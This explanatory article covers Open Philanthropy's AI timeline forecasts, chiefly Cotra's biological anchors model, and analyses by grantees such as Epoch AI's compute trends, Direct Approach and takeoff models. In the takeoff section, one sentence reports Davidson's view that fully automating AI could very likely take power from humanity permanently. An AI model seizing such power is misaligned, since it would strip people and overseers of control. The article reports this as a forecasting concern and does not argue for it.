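# AI safety grantees whose analyses contradict Open Philanthropy's forecasts

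## Open Philanthropy, its grantees and its AI forecasts

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and the dominant funder of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Unlike most foundations, it also does research, and from 2020 its staff published several models of when and how quickly AI might transform the world. Some researchers and organisations partly funded by its grants work on the same questions, and several have reached answers that differ from Open Philanthropy's, sometimes by decades.

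Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped them give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. Its AI safety grants began in 2015. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The new name, Coefficient Giving, marks a shift from mostly serving one donor to advising many.

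Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive affect what Open Philanthropy should fund. If it is ten years away, money should go to people who can do useful work now, whereas training students may be a better use of funds if it is fifty years away. Grantees have reason to care which view prevails because they have few other funders. Scott Alexander guessed that Open Philanthropy held most of the money in the field in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), which explains the funder's main forecast. In 2023, Open Philanthropy referred to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) that staff had told him to expect funding decisions to rest on roughly the published views. His account relies on his memory of private conversations,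 and a former grantee who replied to him doubted that those views had changed the funding of technical research much.

### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the funder's best-known model and released it as a draft in September 2020 under the title *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, she described this more concretely as economic growth about ten times faster than today's.

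Her model estimates the year in which some project could afford the computation, or compute, to train a single transformative model, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. Compute is convenient to forecast because it can be measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. There was also an argument that compute was the real constraint. *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, published by Epoch AI, a forecasting group and Open Philanthropy grantee, explains that many of the algorithms behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. The model has two parts, which estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020 and when anyone could pay for it.

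Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second, so counting one operation per signal gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of that range. Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and judged that engineers tend to do somewhat worse than evolution, so she multiplied the brain estimate by ten. This gave about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running a transformative model.

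Training costs far more than running. At roughly ten operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a model of that speed would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Measurements on existing networks indicate how many examples a network of a given size needs. The cost of each example depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length: how much data a system must process before it can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse at its task. Her unit is the subjective second, the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text. A slot machine gives its verdict in a second or so, while a new company may take ten years. With H for the horizon in subjective seconds, the estimate comes to

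training compute ≈ H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Behind this stand three factors: 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, H subjective seconds per example, and, on these round numbers, some 10¹⁴ examples.

The hardest input to estimate is H, the horizon. Writing an essay takes hours, but a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that step, so it needs only a short horizon. No one knew whether scientific research breaks down in the same way. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in his lay summary *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Cotra also named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years) and divided that range into short, medium and long anchors.

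Three more anchors skip some of these steps. The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain from birth to adulthood. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, hardly more than GPT-3's training run. If so little were enough, existing projects would have stood a good chance of producing TAI by accident, so Cotra raised the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. It multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, assuming the average animal is a nematode worm. The genome anchor gives the model a brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and assumes a long horizon.

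| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 10³ subjective seconds | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 10³ to 10⁶ subjective seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
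| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, 10⁶ to 10⁹ subjective seconds | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI. It lists weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon, while Astral Codex Ten lists 20% and 15%. In both accounts, the weights of the three neural network anchors add up to 65%. Each anchor is a wide distribution, and the weighted mixture gives noticeable probability to anything between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

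The other half of the model concerns affordability, and it has three moving parts.

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. This rate was a compromise between the trend from 2008 to 2018, when halving took three to four years, and the faster trend before it, which had lasted much longer and survived changes of technology. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objected that a return to faster progress was unlikely, and gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

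When Cotra made her forecast, the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For comparison, *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) gives the annual cost of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme as around 0.5% of American GDP.

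As algorithms improve, the same result takes less compute. Cotra wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She thought progress on something as broad as TAI would be slower, so she chose a halving time of two to three and a half years. She also limited the total gain, by an amount that varied by anchor.

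### One path with numbers

This example assumes that transformative AI needs 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, the median of the genome anchor. Hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress halves the FLOP requirement every 2.5 years, a rate within Cotra's range. The largest budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years.

| Year | Compute needed (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
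|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³³ | 10¹⁷ | $10 quadrillion | about $1 million |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 6.3 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $153 billion | $181 billion |

Every five years the cost falls sixteenfold and the budget grows nearly sixfold, and the budget matches the cost late in 2039. At these rates, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays that date by about two and a half years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling.

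The full model does the same for every possible requirement. For each year, it estimates how much compute a project could afford, adjusted for better algorithms. The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution below that amount. The model puts about two-thirds of the weight on anchors centred at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP or higher, or on none of the anchors, which is why its overall median falls later than 2040.

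However, the model uses a distribution only for the requirement. It treats the three trends as single numbers, so the final curve doesn't reflect uncertainty about them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* counted this as the model's main fault. Modest changes to a trend have little effect. For example, if hardware prices halve every 3.5 years, the path above crosses in 2041 or 2042. Astral Codex Ten reports a larger experiment, in which Alexander changed the anchor weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and replaced both halving times, and the median of the whole model moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

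In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Using the higher rate in the worked path, with no limit on the total gain, moves the crossing from 2039 to about 2030. Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and that the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the miss.

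### What the model gave

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the compute for TAI would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the 2050 figure at 47%. The model's median was 2052. Cotra gave her own overall median as 2050, choosing a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision.

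Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results. The median date for transformative AI is 2090 with the conservative inputs and 2040 with the aggressive ones, and the probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. Many forecasters who disagreed with Cotra's headline date were therefore still within the range she thought defensible.

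In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, partly because she had corrected her hardware prices. According to Hadshar, Cotra had based her 2020 estimate on an older chip, overlooked the discounts that big companies get, and overestimated how much of the time chips sit idle. With these corrections, compute was nearly ten times cheaper than she had supposed. In the worked path a factor of ten moves the date by only two and a half years, so most of the shift must have come from elsewhere. Cotra's main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what a model must be able to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow.

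### More than one view inside the funder

Cotra's forecast was the most prominent to come out of Open Philanthropy, but it was never the organisation's official forecast. When she posted it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to circulate the charts, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of AI that could automate all the human work driving science and technology forward at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His forecast was somewhat later than Cotra's, which was for a slightly different event. He called her method the most informative one available and suspected that it erred on the late side, but he preferred to be cautious because he thought the burden of proof lay on those who expected upheaval. In a follow-up essay, *“Biological anchors”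 is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and defended the model as a way to set limits on the date.

Other staff forecasts differed more from Cotra's. According to Epoch AI's summary, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson estimated an 11% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2100, based on how long researchers had tried to build it without success. A grantee who expected no TAI this century would have contradicted Cotra's report but agreed with Davidson's. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff pointed to an earlier date than Cotra's original forecast.

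The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest also disagreed. Their probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people in nearly any job, ranged from about 10% to about 45% by 2043. Cotra, who built the funder's best-known model, gave a median of 2040 for TAI in 2022, which implies better than even odds by 2043. If AGI and TAI are close to the same thing, her forecast was outside the judges' range. When a reader asked how the contest had changed the organisation's view, a staff member answered that Open Philanthropy did not have a single view on such questions.

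Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed, but the organisation's forecasts had a centre that grantees could recognise, close to Cotra's date. The former grantee who disputed much else in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* granted that, if one had to ascribe a belief to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median AI forecast about thirty years off. Yudkowsky argues that tolerance of dissent among the staff shows little about which beliefs determine how the money is spent.

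### What counts as a contradiction

People at Open Philanthropy hold so many different views that a grantee can hardly avoid disagreeing with someone there. Four tests help distinguish substantial contradictions from trivial ones.

A critic may dispute an input to the model, such as the halving time of hardware prices; its structure, such as the premise that compute is what holds AI back; or its conclusion, the date itself. Disputing one doesn't require disputing the others. A critic can reject Cotra's hardware trend and still end up within a few years of her median, or think the whole method worthless and still happen to favour the same decade.

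An analysis that forecasts earlier TAI makes a safety funder's cause more urgent, while one that forecasts a later or more gradual arrival weakens the case for spending heavily now, and perhaps the case for the grantee's own budget. If grants discourage dissent, we would expect the missing analyses to be those that forecast later dates or slower change.

A research institute commits itself to a rival model when it publishes the model under its own name. An employee's personal essay does not commit the institute in the same way, and an institute may well employ people on both sides of a question.

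The last test is whether the grant came before or after the disagreement. A grantee who publishes an unwelcome result while depending on a grant risks losing its renewal. A critic who gets a first grant only after publishing did not take that risk, but the grant is evidence that the funder is willing to support critics, since its staff could read the criticism before awarding the grant.

Grantees may agree with their funder for reasons unrelated to the money. If the money did play a part, its influence could have worked in three ways. Through selection, the funder gives people who already share its outlook the means to publish, without changing anyone's mind. Through anticipation, grantees shape or soften what they say to fit what they believe the funder wants to hear, whether or not anyone has asked them to. Through persuasion, the funder's arguments convince grantees, though the same arguments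 would work equally well on readers it had never funded.

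## Epoch AI's compute measurements and Direct Approach model

Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on how developers build AI systems and uses it to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Seven researchers founded it in April 2022, with Jaime Sevilla as director. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists grantmakers first among the people whose decisions the forecasts should inform, and names Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy as one of two outside advisers. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch its first grant, $1,960,000 in general support, which let Epoch choose what to work on (Open Philanthropy, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*). By the time of its 2022 impact report, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time.

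Epoch AI worked closely with the people whose forecasts it later disputed. It acknowledged Cotra's detailed feedback in its guide to her biological anchors report, and Davidson commented on drafts of two later analyses whose numbers differed from Cotra's. All the disagreements described below came after the first grant.

### Training compute and hardware prices

The founders' first large study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, came out in early 2022 and covered the training compute of more than 100 models. Most papers do not state how much compute a training run used, so Epoch has to estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes two ways to do this. One is to count the operations a network performs on each example, multiply by three to include the work of adjusting its parameters, and multiply again by the number of examples.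 The other is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, how long they ran and the share of peak speed they reached, which Epoch often assumes to be 30%. For example, a thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 30% of peak speed, perform about 8 × 10²² operations.

A larger dataset can greatly change the estimated trend. OpenAI reported in an influential 2018 blog post that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. Over three years, compute would grow about a thousandfold at the first rate and about 64-fold at the second.

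How much computation a dollar buys also depends on how long a chip stays in use. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* sets the lifetime in years at 1.2/(r + 0.1), where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. If chips get 30% faster each year, owners replace them after three years, and if progress stops they keep them for twelve. Epoch multiplied a leading chip's speed by its lifetime, divided by a price of $5,000, and got 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023. Cotra's original assumptions imply a little over half that for the same year. Her corrected 2022 forecast was much higher, at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2025, but Hadshar, using a different Epoch estimate, judged in 2023 that even this was already inaccurate. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on the price assumed for a chip.

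### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch disagreed with Cotra much more clearly on algorithms. One of her sources was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). Its 16-month halving time is for the training compute needed to reach a single target, the accuracy that the image classifier AlexNet achieved in 2012.

Erdil and Besiroglu objected that this result depends heavily on the target accuracy. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early networks could have reached it with somewhat more compute, but important if it is hard, because the old methods might not have reached it with any amount of compute. In their own model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%.

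Their alternative was to fit a single statistical model to all levels of accuracy at once. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and took at most three models from any one paper. The statistical model predicts accuracy from three things: the compute used, the number of training images and the year. If a network from 2020 does better than one from 2015 with the same compute and images, the model credits the difference to algorithms. The halving time then follows from two coefficients:

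halving time = ln 2 × (effect of compute) ÷ (effect of one year).

The fitted effects of 0.154 and 0.159 give about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 months.

Language models are closer to what most people now expect transformative AI to look like. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 of them from 2012 to 2023, all tested on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They then multiplied both quantities by factors that depend on the year, treating better algorithms as equivalent to a larger model and more training text. They tried about 90 versions and chose one that did well at predicting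 the error of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

Cotra had assumed two to three and a half years. The gap looks modest when stated as a halving time, but it compounds:

| Estimate | Halving time | Fall in required compute over ten years | Fall at the ends of the 95% interval |
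|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 7-fold | – |
| Cotra, fastest | 2 years | 32-fold | – |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 180-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months | 10,000-fold | 28-fold to 1 billion-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 months | 20,000-fold | 380-fold to 17 million-fold |

A training run that took 10³³ FLOP in 2020 would take 3 × 10³¹ in 2030 at Cotra's fastest rate, and 5 × 10²⁸ at the rate for language models. However, the intervals are wide, and the slow end of the image study's interval falls inside Cotra's range, so that study alone could not rule out her assumption. The language study could rule it out, at least for language models, because even its slowest plausible rate gives twelve times the improvement of Cotra's fastest over the decade.

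Cotra could reply that both Epoch studies measure progress on narrow tests, and that she had deliberately allowed for slower progress on AI in general. But Ho and colleagues counted only improvements to the main training run, not fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason in steps, or other techniques that improve a model after training, so the total gain was probably larger than they measured. Neither study shows that the pace was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too little data for anything else, and warned readers not to take it as a finding.

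### The Direct Approach

Early in 2023 Epoch went beyond the inputs and proposed a different way to estimate the compute requirement itself. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) criticized Cotra's model for having many free variables, giving a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and making no predictions that anyone could check before human-level AI arrived. They wanted to replace Cotra's biological stand-in, the brain, with something measurable. They called their method the "Direct Approach" because it uses the performance of language models themselves.

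Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources that go into training it. A language model works by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers at DeepMind had fitted this law in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. As N and D increase, the last two terms shrink towards zero. E remains because even a perfect model could not fully predict human writing.

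The loss would reach E only with infinite compute, which is a problem for anyone trying to forecast human-level AI. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore asked how close to E is close enough, and used a thought experiment to answer. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. In theory, the difference between L and E is the average amount of evidence each token gives the judge. The judge can identify a poor model within a sentence, but might need a whole book to be sure about a very good one. The number of tokens the judge needs is the model's k-performance.

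Epoch argues that if a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's over the length of a paper, the model must be able to do what the scientist does. It summarizes this as "indistinguishability implies competence". The reverse does not hold, since a program can beat every human at Go and still play in a way that no one would mistake for a human's. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, because a developer may well find a way to build it that takes less compute than training a model to imitate people this closely.

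Human judges extract less evidence from a text than the ideal judge in the mathematics, who extracts all the evidence in every token. Barnett and Besiroglu accounted for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times as much text a person needs as the ideal judge. Because no one had measured this factor, they polled Epoch's staff, whose answers had a median of about 53. They also described an experiment that could replace the poll, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word, stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and accuracy.

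### A worked example

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate its scaling law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Its loss is 0.25 above the irreducible loss E, using the constants that Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* lists for DeepMind's fit. An ideal judge who starts at even odds needs an average of 1.76 units of evidence to reach 90% confidence. At 0.25 units per token, that takes about seven tokens. A human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 380 tokens, or slightly under 300 words.

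The same arithmetic can run backwards, from the length of a text to the compute required:

| Text the judge reads before being 90% sure | Loss above E | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 380 tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.25 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 5,600 tokens (a typical scientific paper) | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 21,000 tokens (the middle of Epoch's range) | 0.0045 | 10³⁵ |

Under this scaling law, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. A tenfold error in either the estimated length of text or the slowdown factor therefore changes the compute requirement by six and a half orders of magnitude. Epoch's staff were unsure of both. When their ranges are combined, the middle 80% of the distribution spans about 18 orders of magnitude, hardly narrower than the spread Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised in Cotra's model. Their better argument is that experiments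 could narrow this range, whereas it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle which biological anchor is right.

### From a compute requirement to a date

In May 2023 Epoch published an interactive version that turned the requirement into a forecast. For each year, it multiplies the largest training budget by the computation a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms since 2023, and it treats transformative AI as having arrived if the product exceeds the requirement. It repeats the calculation many times with different values drawn from each input's range. The probability for a year is the share of runs in which transformative AI has arrived by then.

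Spending started at about $60 million in 2023 and grew by 34% to 91% a year, up to a ceiling that Epoch AI drew from a range of 0.01% to 1.5% of world output. Epoch took the rate of algorithmic progress from its image study and discounted it, much as Cotra had discounted hers. The middle value of the discount was about a third, which lengthens a nine-month halving time to nearly fourteen months. Epoch also capped the total gain from algorithms, typically at around five orders of magnitude.

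Epoch also lowered the probability of compute requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of about that size had already taken place without producing transformative AI. Then, because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch moved every estimate closer to 10²⁵ by multiplying its distance from that figure on a logarithmic scale by five-sevenths, so that 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Epoch chose the fraction by judgement and offered no measurement to support it.

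With its 2023 default inputs, Epoch's model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% probability that it would arrive by 2050. Hadshar averaged five runs to get these figures because the model's random draws made the results vary slightly. With the slower trends that forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected, the median moved to 2052 or later. The default median was 14 years earlier than Cotra's first median, 2050, but only four years earlier than her revised one, 2040. A grantee worried about losing its grant would have had little reason to withhold a forecast that was earlier than Cotra's.

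Epoch AI warned readers not to take the outputs, including the date, as "the authors' all-things-considered views" and described them as what a well-informed extrapolation of trends might predict. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that introduced the method, Barnett wrote that it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he thought the existing models were probably worse.

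The figures also changed as Epoch revised the inputs. In October 2023, it raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress. The research group Convergence Analysis examined the model in May 2024 and reported a median of 2033, and Epoch's page now gives 2029, with an 85% probability by 2050.

### What it kept from biological anchors

The Direct Approach keeps the second half of Cotra's model almost unchanged. Both models project hardware prices, spending and algorithms to find when a developer could afford enough compute, and both limit spending to a share of economic output. One reader of Barnett's post, who had long praised biological anchors, said that this breakdown had always been its useful core and that he had never loved the comparison of brain sizes. He entered Barnett's estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP into Davidson's takeoff model and got dates between 2029 and 2044.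 Epoch's estimate fitted easily into this Open Philanthropy model, which shows how much of the funder's framework Epoch had accepted.

Epoch replaced the first half of Cotra's model, including its six anchors and their weights. It also gave ranges to the trends that Cotra had treated as single numbers. Her horizon length roughly corresponds to the length of text the judge reads, and in both models this is one of the least certain inputs. Cotra had considered extrapolating AI performance but decided against it, because no one could say what the vertical axis of the graph should measure. The Direct Approach can be read as an answer to that objection, with the judge's reading time as the axis.

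### Objections and replies

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) called the idea "an elegant approach". Other readers doubted that loss could support it. One argued that E is the limit for one kind of network trained on one collection of text, and has nothing to do with human ability. Barnett answered that for a flexible enough network E should approach the true unpredictability of the text, but he conceded that real networks fall short of this, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. He fully granted a related point, that DeepMind had measured its law on internet text, and said he had no data on whether the same constants hold for scientific papers.

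Several readers thought that science was a bad fit for a test of imitation. An important paper differs from all earlier ones, so a model that has learned to produce typical papers may only rehash what is known. Barnett replied that language models could already write original poems, which suggested to him that they learn how to do what writers do. That reply seems weaker for science, because an original poem doesn't have to be correct. Another reader observed that scientists have to run experiments as well as write. Barnett agreed, said that his model predicted only when AI could reason reliably at length, and called the step from there to transformative AI questionable. The published dates rely on that step because they are for transformative AI.

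One reader made a more technical complaint. They thought the forecast date was too early because the model assumes that language has fixed statistical patterns which a long enough sample reveals. What people write depends on events that the text leaves out, and a model that has never acted in the world may confuse causes with coincidences. Others noted that a short text can take a great deal of thought. The equations of physics fit on a page, so the length of a paper may be a poor measure of how long a chain of reasoning a scientist must keep straight.

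Convergence Analysis tested how much the Direct Approach model's median forecast depends on its uncertain inputs. Requiring an AI to fool the judge for ten times as long moved the median from 2033 to 2057. If human judges are nearly ideal and need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge, the median becomes 2076. Convergence's researchers found none of these values wildly implausible, which is a good reason to put little weight on any single date from the model.

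Epoch researchers also challenged the scaling law itself. In April 2024 they reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's formula did not fit it. They also calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to reach the precision it reported, when it probably had around 400. Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into an older version of the forecast that Epoch had released as code. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. With the original scaling law, the interactive version gives 2033 rather than 2054 because of other choices Epoch made between the two versions.

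### Measurements since 2025

Epoch's newer estimates have moved further from Cotra's assumption. Astral Codex Ten compared her 30% yearly improvement with Epoch's figure of 200%, which is a halving time of seven and a half months and would amount to a 59,000-fold gain over a decade. Compute for the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, so the two together gave a 10.7-fold annual increase.

A single test such as ImageNet stops being useful once the best models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore estimates a general level of capability for each model, and measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in compute needed to reach a given level and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. It checks the results against individual cases in which a newer model matched an older one with less compute. It leaves open whether algorithms improve faster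 for large models than for small ones, because the models it starts from are too similar in size. This matters for forecasts because some new methods help only in very large training runs, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may depend on the growth of compute.

Spending has grown faster than the 2023 defaults allowed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. These company-wide totals are not directly comparable with the cost of one training run, but the top of the default range was less than a doubling each year.

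The cost of using AI is falling for reasons that operation counts don't capture. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of how much work chips can do when running trained models, which accounts for the chips' memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both measure hardware in FLOP per dollar, so they would not capture the difference.

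Epoch has also published results relevant to the imagined judge. In December 2026 it reported that American adults could identify AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. This result doesn't give a value for the slowdown factor, because it tested ordinary adults looking at pictures, while the Direct Approach needs trained experts reading long scientific texts. Long pieces of work are still a harder test for models. In November 2026 Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

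## Epoch AI's GATE model and Open Philanthropy's takeoff model

The Direct Approach forecasts when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, but it leaves out how the economy would change as AI took over some work and then nearly all of it. Tom Davidson published a model of that transition for Open Philanthropy in June 2023. Epoch staff helped build it, and Epoch published its own model, GATE, in March 2025.

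### The gap between partial and full automation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably use AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson thought AI at the 100% mark could very likely take power from humanity permanently.

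Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. He called this ratio the effective FLOP gap and considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if better algorithms get the same result from half as many operations, each operation counts double.

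Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a tenfold increase would add some 120 points if the relationship held that far. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. The gap could be much wider if short-horizon training, in Cotra's sense, is enough for the easiest fifth of tasks but the rest need long horizons.

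A wider gap makes takeoff slower. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, it also brings full automation closer, because AI starts doing useful work, including AI research, at a lower level of compute and therefore sooner.

### How partial automation speeds up research

As in Cotra's model, effective compute grows through better software, cheaper computation and larger budgets. Davidson expected investment to accelerate once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments would "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit, and world spending on chips would double every three years. Past data suggested that each doubling of cumulative research spending leads to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys and 1.25 doublings in software efficiency.

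With human effort alone, the model takes about 12 years to cross the gap. However, AI that can do a fifth of all tasks can also do part of the research. When AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. If AI then does its own half in great abundance, the total rises further, until the work left to people holds it back. For a share x of tasks automated, the gain lies between

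1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies the work done by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The upper limit is the cube of the lower one, based on Davidson's guess about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

To estimate roughly how much this speeds up takeoff, suppose AI's share of tasks, x, rises steadily from 20% to 100% as the gap closes, and progress accelerates by the smaller factor, 1/(1 − x). Each step then takes (1 − x) times as long as it would without AI. That multiplier averages 0.4 over the whole gap, so a crossing that would take 12 years without AI takes just under five. Davidson's simulations gave a similar best guess of five years.

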